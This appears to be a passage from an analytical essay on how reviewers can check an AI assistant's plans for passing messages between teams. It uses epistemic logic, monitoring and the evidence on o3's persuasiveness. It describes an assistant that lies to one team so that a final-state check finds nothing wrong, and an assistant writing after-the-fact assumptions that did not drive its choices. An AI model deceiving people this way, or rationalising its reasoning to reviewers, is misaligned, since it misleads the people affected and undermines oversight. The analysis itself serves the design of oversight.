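If the assistant relied on last week's status report, it doesn't know whether the teams are ready, so all four worlds are designated. The plan then fails at message 1, because South isn't ready in two of those worlds and a truthful assistant can't send the message there. If South is already convinced that North isn't ready, the effect of message 2 depends on what kind of hearer South is.

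The last assumption in the table also affects the goal. If each team refuses to move unless it is certain that the other will move at the same time, no fixed number of private messages is enough, as in the coordinated attack problem, and only the joint meeting works. The four-message plan would still pass the check, because the check takes the goal as given and the assistant's goal stops at depth 2.

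A plan may also reach a good final state through a lie. Suppose neither team has agreed to the date. The assistant falsely tells North that South has agreed, so North agrees. It then truthfully tells South that North has agreed, and South agrees too. On Monday both teams switch, and each correctly believes that the other agreed. A reviewer who checks only the final state will find nothing wrong, even though North agreed because of false information.

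If the task description makes it a precondition that each message is true, the check stops this plan at its first step. An assistant that writes its own task description could leave that precondition out, so the reviewer should supply the descriptions of the message types, or test for false beliefs after every message as well as at the end.

### What a reviewer can ask for

A reviewer could accept only plans made of public messages. These are cheap to check, and nobody is left guessing who has heard what. The cost is that everybody learns everything. If South isn't ready, North finds out, and so does anyone else in the meeting. Vague wording doesn't always prevent this. When a team that is ready hears "not both teams are ready", it can work out that the other one is late. (With three or more teams, it couldn't tell which of the others was.)

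A ban on private messages also rules out harmless plans. Bolander's father couldn't arrange a surprise, and a manager couldn't raise a complaint with one employee without telling the whole office. The messages have to be truly public, and a group e-mail may not be, so following the rule often means finding a time when everybody can meet.

Another option is to limit how deeply a plan may nest knowledge. With a limit of 2, a person can still read the goal and judge whether it is right, and nobody has to exchange confirmations of confirmations. But common knowledge exceeds every such limit, so the rule would exclude the joint meeting, the best plan in the example, unless it makes an exception for public announcements. The limit is also easy to get around, because a statement like "South has confirmed" looks like a plain fact of depth 0, but North can infer from it that South knows something.

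Plans with shallow nesting can also be hard. Van de Pol and colleagues showed that checking can be NP-hard for goals of depth 1. The models in EnactToM did poorly at every depth, including on tasks in which an agent only had to learn a fact.

The reviewer could instead require the assistant to state, for each message, what it assumes the recipient believes now and what it expects others to notice. This would have revealed the assumption that determined whether the four-message plan worked. Somebody then has to test these statements, which takes time and requires collecting information about what individual employees think. Asking questions can also change what people believe. If the reviewer asks South whether it knows that North is ready, South learns that North's readiness is in doubt or at least matters to somebody, so the model should include the question as another action.

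Since o3 persuaded people while asking them almost nothing, an assistant that works the same way might also write down plausible assumptions afterwards that played no part in choosing its messages. The reviewer can test whether those assumptions are true, but even if they are, they wouldn't explain why the plan works.

Finally, a reviewer can check beliefs while the plan is running. After message 1, the reviewer compares North's reply with the model's prediction and stops the plan if they differ. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) presents a verifier that monitors conversations with language models as they happen. One of its examples is the muddy children puzzle, written as a conversation, with a record of the possible worlds that remain after each turn.

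In an office, this kind of monitoring requires a person or program to read the replies, which people may not want. It also delays the plan, and an answer such as "understood" is weak evidence of what North believes. Stopping the plan can't undo a message that has already gone out, so messages that do harm on their own should come last. If the plan stops after "South is ready", little has happened, but if it stops after "switch on Monday at nine", one team may switch alone.

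None of these measures deals with persuasion by sheer volume. The only intervention against it with experimental evidence is the limit on speed and length that Hackenburg and colleagues imposed. They used it to find out where the AI's advantage came from, so its value as a safeguard is again an inference. The limit would also slow harmless conversations and leave people with less information.

### How much is a passed check worth?

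The case for formal checks is that they make somebody write down what a plan assumes. Few readers of the four messages would notice that the outcome depends on whether South suspects that North has heard. Many of the failures in EnactToM are also the kind a check can reveal, such as a fact that never reaches the agent who needs it. And a program can track who knows what in cases where the language models that might write such plans have often made mistakes.

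The argument against using an epistemic model to review these plans is that the people in the model may have little in common with real people. The target program in MindGames resembles the agents in such a model because it accepts every statement, draws the right conclusion and never changes what it values. Moore and colleagues calculated what the program would have chosen if it had read the messages that o3 sent to people with assigned values. When those values were hidden from o3, the program would have made the choice o3 wanted in 2% of the games, while the people did so in 51%.

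In about half the games or more, the model was wrong about what the target would choose before anyone had sent a message. The researchers excluded every game in which the target's first choice wasn't the best one by the target's own values. This removed 182 of 366 completed games with assigned values and 224 of 370 with values that people had given in a survey.

Part of the gap comes from how the program works. When two proposals looked equally good, it kept its first choice, whereas a person might do the persuader a favour. In 61% of games, people chose what the program would have chosen, and in another 20% they chose something equally good on the information they had. In the remaining 19%, their choice turned out better than the program's. A better model might close much of the gap, but a reviewer rarely knows in advance which feature the model is missing.

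The program predicted that persuasion would fail where it in fact succeeded, so a reviewer worried about manipulation should put little trust in a check that predicts no change of mind. The earlier argument that it is cautious to assume perfect reasoners when keeping secrets doesn't help here, because it only covers what people can work out for themselves and persuasion can lead them to believe other things.

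A reviewer can rely less on any one model by running the check under several assumptions, as in the example. Even if a plan passes under all of them, the result still depends on the teams believing the messages and acting on them. Some failures depend on far fewer assumptions. The three-message plan failed whether or not the teams suspected anything, because no message gave South reason to think that North knew. South might still have guessed, but the assistant had no grounds for counting on that.
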